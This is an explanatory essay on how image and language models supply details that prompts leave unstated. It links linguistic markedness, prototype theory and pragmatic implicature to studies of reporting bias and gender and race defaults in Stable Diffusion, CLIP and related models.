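# How AI models fill in what a request leaves unsaid, and whether linguistic markedness predicts it

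## Unstated details, marked words and typical examples

A generative model is a computer program that turns a written request, often called a prompt, into an output such as an image, a story or a piece of software. The request is nearly always much less detailed than the output, so the model has to supply the missing details. Speakers also leave out details that they expect their hearers to assume, and hearers assume them. In linguistics, the theory of markedness describes which values people leave unstated, and in psychology, prototype theory describes which examples they treat as typical. Both theories are about humans, but they yield fairly definite predictions about how a model that learned from human text and pictures will fill in missing details.

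### What a request leaves open

In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestrio (2026) sent four near-synonymous requests, including "a person, photorealistic", to two commercial image generators and tallied the results. That request specifies the style but not the person's age, sex or skin colour. A realistic picture of a person shows all of these, along with a haircut, clothes and a direction of light, whether or not anyone asked for them.

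A novelist working from the same words could write for pages without giving the hero's skin colour. How much a request leaves open depends on the kind of output as well as the wording. A request for a program that sorts a list of names leaves open how to handle capital letters, accents and duplicate entries, though skin colour is irrelevant.

An *underspecified request* leaves open at least one attribute or requirement that the output must settle. A *default* is the value a model supplies most often when the request does not state one. Identifying a default takes many outputs. One picture of a man is almost no evidence of it, because image models' outputs are partly random and the next picture may show a woman. Defaults also vary in strength. A model that draws men 55% of the time has the same default as one that draws them 99% of the time, but only the second would strike most users as odd.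 When an attribute has many possible values, such as the city where a story takes place, the default may account for well under half of the outputs.

Underspecification is easy to confuse with ambiguity. "A bat on a table" is ambiguous because "bat" has two separate meanings and the writer had one of them in mind. "A person on a chair" is underspecified because it has a single meaning that fits billions of different people. An old test from semantics separates the two. "Anna saw a bat and so did Ben" sounds like a bad pun if Anna saw the animal and Ben saw a baseball bat. "Anna saw a person and so did Ben" sounds normal even if Anna saw a woman and Ben saw a man.

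The difference matters for judging a model. Drawing the wrong kind of bat is an error, but an elderly woman and a young man both fit a request for "a person". Any fault in how the model chooses between them shows only over many pictures. Asking the user to clarify also works less well here, because a user who wrote "a person" may not have had a particular kind of person in mind, whereas a user who wrote "bat" knows which kind they meant.

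In phonology, the study of the sound systems of languages, "underspecification" is a formal device for leaving out details that a rule can supply, much as a model fills in what a request leaves unsaid. In some analyses, the mental dictionary records that the sound *d* is voiced, meaning that the vocal cords vibrate, but records no voicing value for *t*. A general rule then makes every sound of this type voiceless if it has no recorded value. The idea that only one value of a pair needs to be stated goes back to the 1930s.

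### Lions and lionesses

Nikolai Trubetzkoy and Roman Jakobson, two Russian members of the Prague school of linguistics, introduced markedness as a claim about pairs of sounds. In some pairs, one sound has a property that the other lacks, as *d* has voicing and *t* does not. Trubetzkoy called that property the "mark". Bybee (2010) recounts in *Markedness* that he noticed that when a language suspends such a contrast in some position, the unmarked sound, the one without the mark, appears there. German suspends the contrast between *d* and *t* at the end of a syllable, and speakers pronounce *t*, so *Rad* ("wheel") and *Rat* ("advice") sound alike. The unmarked *t* therefore represents both sounds in that position, though it contrasts with *d* where both are possible.

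Jakobson extended the idea to grammar and vocabulary in 1932, a step that Shapiro, in *The Sense of Grammar*, treats as the beginning of a unified account of linguistic structure. Jakobson's example was the Russian pair *osël* ("donkey") and *oslíca* ("female donkey"). A similar English pair is "lion" and "lioness". "Lioness" conveys that the animal is female, but "lion" usually leaves the sex unspecified. Lindemann, in *Markedness in Gendered Speech*, illustrates this with the sentence "There are 1,905 lions in Southeast Angola", where "lions" includes both sexes. Replacing "lions" with "lionesses" would limit the count to females.

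Yet many English speakers also accept the exchange "Is that a lioness? No, a lion", in which "lion" can only mean a male. The unmarked form therefore has a general reading, which leaves the attribute unspecified, and a narrow reading, which indicates the opposite of the marked form. Explicit contrast brings out the narrow reading, and some words favor one reading much more strongly than others. According to Lindemann, "lion" is mostly general, "prince" is always narrow, and "actor" is ambiguous enough that "Who is your favorite actor?" leaves some people unsure whether they may name a woman.

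Whether a word covers both sexes can also depend on whether the speaker is talking about a group or an individual. Haspelmath (2006), in *Against markedness (and what to replace it with)*, applied several tests to a series of such pairs. An English speaker can report having seen a lion and add that it was a lioness. In German, the plural *Ärzte* ("doctors") easily covers a mixed group, but a speaker who says *Ich sah einen Arzt* ("I saw a doctor") cannot comfortably add that the doctor was a woman. This may be relevant to image models, because a picture always shows particular people. A word that includes women in a sentence about doctors in general may no longer do so when a model has to draw one doctor.

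The best-known human case is the *generic masculine*, the use of a masculine form for mixed groups or for people whose gender is unknown. Examples are "policeman" and the "his" in Lindemann's sentence "The reader should temper his expectations". Writers who use the form intend the general reading, but in experiments that Balestrio cites, listeners tended to take it as referring to men even when explicitly told to interpret it generically.

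The phrase "a person" has no masculine ending, so if models respond to it mostly with men, or mostly with women, the cause must be something other than the grammar of the request.

### From word pairs to kinds of people

Jakobson saw that the asymmetry was not confined to grammar. Wurzel opens *On Markedness* with a letter Jakobson wrote to Trubetzkoy in 1930. The Cheka, the early Soviet secret police, presumed that everyone belonged to the anti-Bolshevik White Guard until proven otherwise. In that setting, Jakobson remarked, Soviet allegiance was the marked element. The unmarked value was the one the police presumed without being told, and they presumed it because they were suspicious, not because they had counted how many people held each allegiance.

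Waugh (1982), in *Marked and unmarked*, extended the analysis to social categories in general, with pairs such as male and female, white and black, hearing and deaf, heterosexual and homosexual. In this extended sense, a value is *marked* if people single it out in words, even without a suffix like "-ess", and *unmarked* if they take it for granted and usually leave it unmentioned. For example, "woman writer" and "deaf lawyer" are familiar English phrases, while "hearing lawyer" sounds strange outside a conversation about deafness. Scholars of race have made the corresponding argument about whiteness, which Balestrio summarises as an unmarked norm against which other identities become visible.

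The unmarked value depends on the category. The linguist Peter Tiersma showed this in 1982 with nouns in Frisian, a language of the northern Netherlands. Some Frisian nouns had different stems in the singular and the plural, and speakers were starting to use one stem for both. For most nouns they kept the singular stem, as markedness theory would predict, since the singular is normally the unmarked number. For things that people mostly meet in pairs or groups, they kept the plural stem. The old word for "arm" was *earm*, with the plural *jermen*, and speakers rebuilt the singular as *jerm*. Bybee lists horns, stairs, tears and geese among the other nouns of this sort. Tiersma called this *local markedness*, meaning markedness relative to a category, which can reverse the general pattern.

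Occupations show the same reversal. Haspelmath contrasts "priest" and "priestess", from a profession that men dominated, with "nurse" and "male nurse", from one that women dominate. Male is the unmarked value for people in general, but for nurses it is marked with an adjective.

Reversals also happen over time. In several Mayan languages of southern Mexico, the word *čih* meant "deer". When Europeans brought sheep, speakers called them "cotton deer". As sheep became more important in daily life, speakers dropped the qualifier. In one dialect, Tenejapa Tzeltal, *čih* on its own can now only mean "sheep", and speakers add the word for "wild" to refer to a deer. Such a default depends on what a community talks about and can reverse within a few centuries.

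### Twelve meanings of one word

Haspelmath tells the Mayan story while arguing that linguists should stop using the word "markedness". He counts twelve senses of it in the literature and groups them under complexity, difficulty, abnormality and correlations among several such properties. A form may count as marked because it has an extra ending, because it is hard to pronounce, because it is rare in texts, because what it describes is rare in the world, or because few languages have it. The single word seemed useful because these properties often occur together, but they don't always. Wurzel, who wants to keep the concept, points out that the English plural with "-s" has a visible mark but is the normal way to form a plural, while "sheep", which has no plural ending, is the exception.

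Haspelmath proposes that frequency of use explains most of what linguists attribute to markedness in grammar and vocabulary. People shorten expressions they use often and add words to rare ones. English speakers mention hens' eggs far more often than ostrich eggs, so they call a hen's egg an "egg" but add a word for an "ostrich egg". The supposedly unmarked adjective in a pair is also more frequent. In English texts, "long" occurs about twice as often as "short", and "deep" more than six times as often as "shallow".

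He insists that the relevant frequency is how often people mention something in speech and text, not how often it occurs in the world. There are far more beetles than dogs, but people talk far more about dogs. They also say "eat" much more often than "go to the bathroom", though the two activities are presumably about equally common.

Bybee is more sympathetic to the tradition. She agrees that a term that has come to mean little more than "unusual" loses its scientific value, but she thinks the asymmetries Jakobson and his successors found are real and need explaining, probably by several causes at once.

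Haspelmath's complaint applies to the question of what a model supplies. The claim that models "prefer the unmarked" is untestable until somebody says which of the twelve senses of the term is meant. The narrow sense that matters for an unstated detail is whether people tend to mention a value or leave it out, which researchers can measure by counting. Used this way, "unmarked" may add nothing to "seldom mentioned". The term is useful only if the pattern of what people mention predicts a model's defaults better than a plain count of how often each value occurs.

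### Robins and penguins

Psychologists approached defaults through the study of categories. In the 1970s the American psychologist Eleanor Rosch showed that people consider some members of a category better examples than others. This contradicted the classical theory of concepts, in which a category is a definition and everything that meets it is an equally good member. Rosch asked students to rate, on a seven-point scale, how good an example of its category each item was, and the students agreed closely with one another. They rated robins as excellent examples of birds, penguins and ostriches as poor ones, and an orange as a much better example of a fruit than an olive. *Typicality* is the degree to which people judge something to be a good example of its category.

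The ratings also predicted how people behaved in other tasks. In timed experiments, people confirmed that a robin is a bird faster than they confirmed the same of a less typical bird. When asked to list members of a category, they also tended to name typical ones first.

One of Rosch's demonstrations closely resembles the situation of a model given a vague prompt. She took sentences that used a category name, such as one about twenty or so birds perching on the telephone wires outside a window, and replaced the name with that of a member of the category. The sentence still makes sense with "sparrows" but becomes absurd with "turkeys". The word "birds" doesn't specify size or the ability to perch on a wire, so readers had filled in both.

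Rosch and Carolyn Mervis also proposed a reason why some members of a category are more typical than others. They asked people to list the attributes of many items and found that the typical ones share the most attributes with other members of their category and the fewest with members of neighbouring categories. A robin, for example, is small, sings, flies and nests in trees, as many birds do.

The *prototype* of a category is the example or bundle of features that people judge most typical of it. Prototype theory holds that people store something like this bundle and judge new cases by their resemblance to it. *Not cheating on the Turing Test* (Alberts, 2020) reviews two of its main rivals. Exemplar theory holds that people compare a new case with individual cases they remember, while the "theory theory" holds that a concept is more like a small explanation of how a kind of thing works.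 Proponents of all these theories accept the typicality findings, and the predictions about defaults come from those findings rather than from any one theory.

An unmarked value concerns one attribute, such as number or sex, whereas a prototype combines several. Someone who pictures a typical nurse pictures a woman, a uniform, a hospital corridor and probably a particular age. If typicality drives a model's choices, the details it fills in should together fit one familiar type. Markedness alone gives no reason to expect this.

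### Where the explanations part company

In everyday cases, a common detail is also typical and goes unmentioned. Most people have two arms, the typical person has two arms, and nobody writes "a two-armed man". So when a model draws a man with two arms, we can't tell which of these three properties guided it. To find out, we need cases where a detail has some of these properties but not others.

Frequency, typicality and how often people mention something don't always match. There are more chickens alive than any other bird, yet people rate them as rather poor examples of birds. Blue is surely the typical colour of the sky, yet writers mention blue skies constantly because a fine day is worth remarking on. Women are half of humanity, yet they are very often the marked value, named with a suffix or an extra adjective. Asked for "a person", a model that drew people in proportion to their numbers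 would draw women about half the time, while one that followed the general pattern of markedness would draw mostly men.

General markedness and typicality make opposite predictions for "a nurse", because the general default for people is male but the prototype of a nurse is female. If a model draws a woman, typicality has predicted correctly for that request and general markedness has not. Local markedness also predicts a woman, since people say "male nurse", and so does simple frequency, since most nurses are women. Distinguishing among these three explanations takes many categories, preferably including some in which the sex that people picture is not the one that predominates in the job.

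Local markedness is testable only if researchers count phrases like "male nurse" and "female nurse" in text to establish which value people mention before looking at any pictures. If they can choose the relevant category after seeing the output, they can call any result unmarked relative to some category.

### What hearers infer from ordinary and odd wording

Markedness and prototypes describe which value is expected, while pragmatics explains why a hearer who is told nothing should settle on it. Pragmatics is the study of how people get from what a speaker literally said to what the speaker meant. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that hearers assume speakers are cooperative and draw extra conclusions, which he called implicatures, from that assumption. Laurence Horn in 1984 and Stephen Levinson in 2000 developed this into principles that link the form of an expression to the normality of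 what it describes.

Levinson's I-principle (the "I" stands for informativeness) lets a hearer add to a plain description whatever is normal for such cases. If Bill "stopped the car", he presumably pressed the brake pedal, though the sentence would still be true if he had stopped it some other way. An *I-implicature* is the inference that something described in the ordinary way is an ordinary case.

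In Maidu, a Native American language of California, *majdy* means "human being", but hearers ordinarily take it to mean a Maidu person, since a speaker who meant a Yana or a white person would have added a word. Haspelmath argues that the general sense, together with what everyone in the community expects, is enough to produce the narrow one, so the noun needs no second meaning. A model whose training texts come mostly from one part of the world could similarly take "a person" to mean someone from there.

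The M-principle, where M stands for manner, covers the opposite case. If a speaker says that Bill "caused the car to stop", the hearer may infer that he did it in an unusual way, perhaps by pulling the handbrake from the passenger seat or putting sugar in the tank. "Bill stopped the car" can describe the same event, but it is shorter and more usual, and a cooperative speaker would not choose the longer wording without a reason. Levinson writes that "what is said in an abnormal way indicates an abnormal situation", and the hearer's inference is called an *M-implicature*. Horn described the result as a division of labour, in which the short, familiar expression is used for the stereotypical situation and the roundabout one for the remaining situations.

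Hearers can drop both inferences. A speaker may add, without contradiction, that Bill stopped the car by driving it into a hedge. Such an inference is a guess about what the speaker probably meant, so a cooperative hearer gives it up as soon as the speaker adds something that counts against it.

The bet is more complicated for a request than for a report. Someone who reports having met "a nurse" met a particular nurse and chose not to mention the nurse's sex, so the omission carries information. Someone who asks for a picture of "a nurse" may have no particular nurse in mind. The omission could mean "the usual kind", as in the narrow reading of "lion". It could equally mean "any kind will do", as in the general reading, which gives no reason to favour the typical nurse. The model must draw somebody either way, and nobody can tell from one picture which reading it followed.

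### Three predictions

Carried over from people to models, these ideas come down to three claims that experiments can test.

1. When a request leaves an attribute unstated, the model supplies the unmarked value.
2. It supplies that value more often than the value occurs in the world.
3. When a request describes something in an unusual way, the model produces an unusual case.

The first prediction fails if models regularly fill in unstated details with values that people bother to mention. The general and local versions of this prediction imply opposite defaults for nurses. Typicality is an alternative explanation to both versions.

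Reporting bias, the tendency to omit what is expected and mention what is not, gives a reason to expect the excess in the second prediction. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90 of every 100 nurses are women, and that writers mention the sex of one in ten female nurses and eight in ten male nurses. Of the nurses whose sex goes unmentioned, 81 are women and 2 are men. A reader who meets a plain "nurse" in such texts should therefore be about 98 per cent confident that the nurse is a woman, although only 90 per cent of nurses are. This inference is sound for reports, but a model that had correctly learned how people write, and so applied the same inference to requests, would draw a smaller share of male nurses than actually exists.

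However, an excess of typical values does not by itself establish that markedness is the cause. A program that always chose the most likely value would draw 100 female nurses out of 100, even if what writers omit had no effect on it. Measuring an excess also requires a baseline. A baseline for sex is fairly easy to find, but the one for skin colour depends on whether the comparison is with the world's population, one country's population or the model's users.

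The third prediction is the most demanding, because a model must respond to the choice of wording as well as the literal content. The fair test is a pair of requests that are true of exactly the same things, one phrased normally and the other laboriously. If the outputs do not differ, the model has missed the M-implicature. If they differ but the laborious request does not shift them towards unusual cases, the model has reacted to the words without drawing the inference a human hearer would.

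## How training data leaves out what people expect

Generative models learn from text people wrote and pictures people captioned. Writers mention some values of an attribute much more readily than others, so their mentions don't add up to a fair picture of the world. This affects which values models fill in.

### Murder, breathing and red hair

*Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) describes the problem for programs that collect general knowledge from text. Such programs usually treat a claim as more reliable the more often they find it. But in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, "murdered" appears 2.8 million times and "breathed" only 725,000 times. "Was late" appears fifteen times as often as "was on time". One program extracted almost a million instances of the fact that a person may have eyes, but fewer than 1,600 of the fact that a person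 may have a spleen. Another system, Cyc, once concluded that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because all the people in its database from that period were.

Gordon and Van Durme call this gap between the world and its description reporting bias, and attribute it to two habits. Writers leave out what readers can take for granted, as Grice's account of conversation predicts. Writers also favour what their readers care about. Reports of a forest fire, for example, give the number of houses destroyed but not the number of chipmunks killed. Because writers may include unsurprising facts that readers care about, how expected a fact is does not fully determine whether they mention it.

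Hair colour shows why raw counts are a poor measure of markedness. A redhead is far more likely than a brown-haired person to have their hair colour mentioned, but "brown hair" still appears more often than "red hair" in the same web text, about 595,000 times to 383,000, because there are so many more brown-haired people. The useful measure is the *marking rate*, the share of cases with a given value in which the text mentions that value.

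### What an omission implies

The invented nurses in the discussion of reporting bias above were an example of a general calculation. Let P(v) be the share of cases that have value v, and m(v) the marking rate for that value. The share of all cases that have value v and go unmentioned is P(v) × (1 − m(v)). Dividing by the total for all values gives the probability of v when the text is silent:

P(v | not mentioned) = P(v) × (1 − m(v)) ÷ Σ P(u) × (1 − m(u))

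The sum runs over every value u that the attribute can have. When there are only two values, the odds of the first against the second among the unmentioned cases are the overall odds multiplied by (1 − m₁) ÷ (1 − m₂).

If writers mention both values at the same rate, that multiplier is 1 and an omission carries no information, even if the rate is high. The multiplier also stays close to 1 if both rates are low. Suppose writers mention one value in 1% of cases and the other in 0.1%. The first is ten times as marked as the second, yet leaving the attribute out changes the odds by less than 1%. The effect can be large only if writers mention at least one of the values often.

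The formula also shows when markedness and frequency predict different defaults. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 60% of cases have value A and 40% have value B, and that writers mention A 80% of the time and B 10% of the time. Of every 100 cases, writers leave A unmentioned in 12 and B unmentioned in 36. A model that learned from these texts would supply B three times out of four, although A is more common in the world.

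### Engineers and mechanics

Testing this on a real model requires access to its training data. Stable Diffusion, a 2022 image generator, is convenient to test because it was trained on LAION, a public collection of billions of captioned web images. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) compared the people in those images with the people in images the model generated.

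Of the training images with "engineer" in the caption, 25% show women. The share is 40% where the caption also indicates gender and 10% where it does not. These three percentages are enough to work out the marking rates. The overall figure lies exactly halfway between the other two, so about half the captions must indicate gender. For 1,000 images, that implies the following counts:

| | Women | Men | Total |
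|---|---|---|---|
| Caption indicates gender | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Caption does not | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Total | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |

The marking rate is therefore 200 out of 250, or 80%, for women and 300 out of 750, or 40%, for men. Seshadri and colleagues do not report these rates, which are approximate because they are calculated from rounded percentages. The formula then gives 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 for women and 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45 for men, so women make up 10% of the engineers whose gender goes unmentioned. The model also drew women 10% of the time when the prompt didn't specify the engineer's gender.

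Seshadri and colleagues do give the marking rates for mechanics. Captions indicated gender for 68% of the female mechanics and 30% of the male ones. By the odds formula, when a caption leaves gender out, the odds that the mechanic is a woman fall by slightly more than half. Across the 62 occupations they studied, the more women there were in an occupation's images, the smaller the share of its captions that indicated a woman (a correlation of −0.46), as local markedness predicts.

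However, a gender indicator in this study is broader than a marked form in linguistics. The researchers used software that guesses gender from first names, so a caption could count as gendered just because it named somebody. A caption writer who names Brad Draper, percussion teacher, is not singling out his sex. Names probably explain much of the 40% rate for male engineers, since it would be very surprising if people wrote "male engineer" that often.

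### How much of the excess disappears

The second prediction was that models supply the unmarked value more often than it occurs in the world. Seshadri and colleagues tested a related claim, that the model exaggerates the imbalances in its own training data. For each occupation they used four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and made 500 images with each. They compared these with 500 training images, using an automatic classifier for perceived gender. If G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T the percentage in the training images, then

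amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

For engineers, this is 15 percentage points (40 − 25) when measured against all the training images, and zero (40 − 40) when measured against only the images whose captions omit gender.

The averages show how much depends on which captions serve as the baseline:

| Training captions used for comparison | Average amplification, in points |
|---|---|
| All captions naming the occupation | 12.57 |
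| Those without gender indicators | 8.66 |
| Those worded most like the prompts | 6.76 |
| Those worded like the prompts and without gender indicators | 4.35 |

Similar wording between captions and prompts matters because people use occupation words in several ways. LAION captions containing "president" refer to presidents of business associations and basketball teams as well, but the prompt "a photo of the face of a president" made the model draw national leaders, often American ones. Captions worded like the prompt also mostly accompanied pictures of national leaders.

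In a final experiment, the researchers used the training captions as prompts, and amplification fell to 0.68 points. It was 2.05 points for captions without gender indicators. This early model therefore came close to reproducing the proportions in its data when the prompts matched the wording of the captions. It mostly did not behave like the program imagined earlier, which always picks the most likely value.

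The remaining 4.35 points have no settled explanation and vary by prompt. The remainder was 1.11 points, too small to distinguish from zero, for prompts beginning "A photo of the face of", and 8.72 points for those beginning "A portrait photo of". The model generated mostly men for a portrait photo of an attorney and mostly women for an attorney at work. Part of the remainder may come from CLIP, a separate model that Stable Diffusion used to interpret prompts and whose training data are not public.

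The averages also leave out every occupation that was mostly women in the training data but mostly men in the output, or the reverse. Such a reversal is the strongest effect that unequal marking rates can have, so the study may be missing some of the most relevant cases.

Whichever comparison is used, a user who asked for an engineer still got a man nine times out of ten. The matched captions show that the model had learned a real pattern in how people write captions and applied it to requests, where a missing word may mean only that the user has no preference.

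### What a plain count predicts

Counting who appears with which word predicts the model's behaviour rather well, which weakens the case for markedness. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used classifiers to label the perceived gender and race of about 200 million people in a 400-million-image version of LAION. For each of more than 2,000 social categories, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", they took the images whose captions contained the word and calculated the share showing women. They then compared these shares with the gender associations in two kinds of model.

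A linear fit accounted for 60–70% of the variation in gender bias, both in CLIP models trained on this dataset and in early versions of Stable Diffusion trained on similar data. The count combined captions that mentioned gender with captions that did not. Most of the differences between categories can therefore be explained without a theory of what people leave out.

That result is compatible with the engineer figures, because a good fit is weak evidence about the overall level. Suppose marking rates were the same in every occupation, high for women and low for men. Omission would then lower the share of women in every occupation, but a plain frequency count would still predict which occupations came out more female than others.

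The labels also show that the dataset's gender imbalance is small. About 42% of the people in it appear to be men and 35% women, with the rest unclear or mixed, so men make up about 55% of those with a clear gender. Girrbach and colleagues attribute CLIP's male default to this surplus, but on its own the surplus would justify only a weak default.

### Round cookies

Social attitudes influence how people write about women engineers, but image models also have strong defaults for everyday objects that few people have strong attitudes about. *GRADE* (Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2024) found such defaults for cookies, suitcases and clocks. The language model GPT-4o wrote six prompts for each of 100 everyday concepts. Three prompts put the thing in a familiar setting and three in a strange one, such as a cookie in a volcano crater. None specified the attributes under study. Twelve image models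 then each made 100 pictures for every prompt, 720,000 in all.

GPT-4o also answered questions about each picture, such as "What is the shape of the cookie?", by choosing from a list of possible values. In a check on 1,000 images, its answers matched the majority of three human annotators 90.2% of the time. The researchers then scored the variety of the answers by their *normalized entropy*. If p(v) is the share of pictures with value v and the list contains k values, the score is

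−Σ p(v) log₂ p(v) ÷ log₂ k

The score is 0 when every picture has the same value and 1 when all values are equally common. With two possible values, a 98–2 split scores 0.14 and an 80–20 split scores 0.72, so a score can be fairly high even when one value is much more common than the other. Rassin and colleagues therefore also count what they call default behaviours, where a single value appears in at least 80% of the pictures. A value that appears in 60% of the pictures doesn't qualify, even if it is far more common than any other.

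The average scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.64. Depending on the model, between 39% and 56% of the 405 combinations of concept and attribute had a default. In one case, 98% of the cookies were round. Stable Diffusion XL drew detectives as male 99.6% of the time, and FLUX.1-schnell, a model from 2024, never drew a digital clock when asked for a clock. Stable Diffusion 1.1 drew 97.4% of its bricks in stacks.

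Most of these defaults are consistent with every theory. Round cookies, for example, are common and typical, and people seldom call them round. Comparing the models' output with their training data gives better evidence about causes, and Rassin and colleagues could do this for three early Stable Diffusion models. For 50 combinations of concept and attribute, they collected LAION captions that named the concept but neither stated nor implied the attribute. For round cookies, they could use "A cookie on a table" but not "a classic chocolate chip cookie", which implies a round one. They then gave the same captions to the models as prompts.

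The generated pictures varied about as much as the training pictures, with variation scores of 0.62 to 0.68 for the generated pictures and 0.64 to 0.65 for the training pictures. The frequency of each attribute value also matched closely, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.88. For newly written prompts, the correlations were still 0.61 to 0.72. The models had learned what things look like when captions leave the attribute out, and this carried over to prompts they had not seen.

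Rassin and colleagues call omission in captions a key reason for the lack of variety. Their comparison does not quite establish this because, unlike the engineer table, it leaves out pictures whose captions state the attribute. If cookies are round just as often in pictures whose captions state their shape, the frequency of round cookies alone would produce the same match. For objects, it is still unknown how much of the default comes from omission.

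Larger models also tended to produce less varied outputs, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and score across the twelve models. The models also differ in design and training data, so size may not be the cause. The newest ones, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, had the lowest scores. No comparison with their training data shows whether this uniformity came from the data or from later steps that narrow a model's outputs.

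### Who gets the bare label "person"

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 and trained on 400 million captioned images, measures how well a piece of text fits an image. In *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) used it to test when an unmarked description fits a photograph better than a marked one. The photographs came from FairFace, a collection of faces that human raters had sorted by apparent race, gender and age.

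For each photograph, they had CLIP compare how well it fitted "a photo of a person" and seven labels that named a race, such as "a photo of a Black person". They counted the face as unmarked if "a photo of a person" fitted best. They repeated the test with labels for gender and age.

The bare label beat the race or ethnicity labels for 47.9% of White faces, fewer than 17% of Middle Eastern faces and 5% or less of faces in each of the other five groups. It beat the gender labels for 26.7% of men and 15.2% of women. Some of the largest gaps were between age groups. The bare label beat the age labels for 57.9% of people in their thirties, 6.7% of those over 70 and fewer than 1% of children under ten.

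The marking-rate formula applies almost directly here because Wolfe and Caliskan compared equal numbers of faces from each group. White faces were one seventh of the sample but more than half of the faces that kept the bare label. The imbalance therefore comes entirely from how CLIP matched words to faces.

Age and gender also interact. CLIP left 62.2% of men in their forties unmarked for age but only 45.1% of women of the same age. Among teenagers, however, it marked girls for age less often than boys, and for gender more often. This resembles local markedness, because the attribute CLIP marks depends on the person's other attributes.

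Even so, describing White men as CLIP's default person overstates the result. CLIP preferred a racial label to the bare one for just over half of White faces, and a gender label for nearly three quarters of men. The formula requires only a difference in marking rates, which the test shows. A later study, *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024), compared "a photo of a person" with "a photo of a white person" in three collections of faces. CLIP preferred the bare label for 51%, 54% and 33% of White faces. In two of the collections, it preferred the bare label much less often for other groups.

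These tests start from a picture and ask for a description, which is the reverse of requesting an image. CLIP's associations could still influence generated pictures through Stable Diffusion, which used CLIP to interpret prompts. According to *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Ghosh and Caliskan later found that Stable Diffusion's images of "a person" most resembled light-skinned Western men.

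### Mentions of race in running text

Captions may be a special case, because their writers describe something the reader can see. In *Introducing MARB*, Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez (2025) looked for the same asymmetry in ordinary text and in models trained on it. They begin with two captions from a photo collection that both describe a girl in a pink dress. One calls her "a little girl" and the other "an Asian girl".

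In a 20-billion-word collection of online news, "Black" was the most frequent racial adjective before "person", "woman" and "man", and "white" came second. This doesn't fit the idea that whiteness always goes unmentioned. But the counts were far from proportional to each group's share of the US population. All the adjectives except "white" were most common before "woman", so writers seem to mention race more readily when the person is a woman.

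By a rough calculation, these omissions have little effect by themselves. "Black woman" accounts for about 1.6% of all uses of "woman" in the news collection. If 12% of the women in these articles are Black, roughly the share in the US population, the marking rate for Black women is about 13%, and the formula puts their share of those described simply as "a woman" at 10.6%. The omitted adjective therefore lowers the estimate by little more than a point, compared with 15 points for the engineers. If a model makes nearly every unspecified woman white, the main cause must be something else, perhaps the training images. In the LAION images that Girrbach and colleagues labelled, people perceived as White outnumbered those perceived as Black, the next largest group, by about four to one.

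Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez took 28,500 sentences from the web containing "a person", "a woman" or "a man" and inserted adjectives for race, sexuality, gender identity or disability. They measured how much less predictable each insertion made the sentence for a language model. If a model has learned which of these traits people tend to mention, adding "white" should make a sentence less predictable than adding an adjective that writers use more readily.

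Experiments with six models found a pattern like the one in news text. The models were more receptive to adjectives for race and queerness in sentences about women, especially "Asian". This shows that models reproduce how often people mention a value. But a phrase can be frequent because writers single out a group or because they write about many of its members, so the result does not measure a marking rate.

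### Whether text teaches typicality

To supply typical values, models must first learn which values people find typical. Text is an unreliable source for this because people rarely state what is obvious, such as that a robin is a bird. It does contain indirect clues, though. Gordon and Van Durme note that "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people have two legs, and that "The tree had no branches" would be odd unless trees usually had them.

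Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2021) tested this in *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?*, using Rosch's ratings of 565 items in ten categories. They gave language models the beginning of a sentence, such as "A robin is a", and measured the probability of the category name as the next word. If the models had learned typicality, "bird" should be more probable after "robin" than after "penguin".

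The models' probabilities correlated only modestly with Rosch's ratings, at between 0.24 and 0.41. A crude program based only on which short sequences of words occur in Wikipedia did nearly as well as some of the models. In a second test, the researchers gave the models a statement that robins had some invented property and measured how probable this made the claim that all birds had it. People draw such conclusions more readily from typical members of a category, and the models again showed a weak version of this effect.

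*Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models* (Roberts, Moore and colleagues, 2023) repeated the first test on many slightly altered copies of each model, as a psychologist would test many people. Typicality effects appeared mainly in categories that were frequent in the training text, where they explained up to about 20% of the variation. It also found no correlation between how typical an item is and how often it occurs in the training text. If that holds more widely, a model that follows typicality is not just following word frequency, and experiments can separate the two.

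These results are dated, because the models were from the generation of BERT and GPT-2 (2018 and 2019). In most of the model families that Misra and colleagues tested, the larger versions agreed better with people. Both studies also tested models on going from an item to its category. A model answering a request has to go the other way, from "a bird" to a particular bird, and it could be good at one task and poor at the other.

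### More data and machine-written captions

Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* that reporting bias won't fade as datasets grow, because a billion more captions by people with the same habits will have the same gaps. They studied four things that captions usually omit: where objects are relative to each other, how many there are, what is absent, and what happened before or will happen after. They estimate that only 0.1% of captions in LAION describe a spatial relation visible in the image.

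They then tested 32 versions of CLIP that differed in size and amount of training data. Increasing either did not improve spatial or temporal understanding, and it improved negation very little. Counting, which captions mention more often, improved, but far too slowly to reach human level at any realistic scale. Adding translated captions from other languages did not help, which suggests that speakers of other languages leave out these details too.

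Machine-written captions did not solve the problem. GPT-4 wrote many of the captions used to train LLaVA-1.5, an image-reading model, and was told to include the number and position of objects. About 12% of the training texts contained counting words, but only about 6% gave a correct count of something visible. In COCO, an older collection of human-written captions, the figure was about 10%.

Telling human writers explicitly what to include worked much better. When Kamath and colleagues had people caption 100 photographs under COCO's original instructions, 2 of the captions mentioned something absent. When the instructions directly asked for mentions of absent things, 52 did. Requiring longer captions without saying what to include mostly produced more of what people already mentioned.

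This is only indirect evidence about defaults. Kamath and colleagues deliberately excluded attributes such as the colour of bananas, reasoning that a model can learn "yellow" from other objects and still recognise a yellow banana. But recognising a yellow banana is a different task from choosing a banana's colour when the request doesn't give one, and a model that does the first perfectly could still draw every banana yellow.

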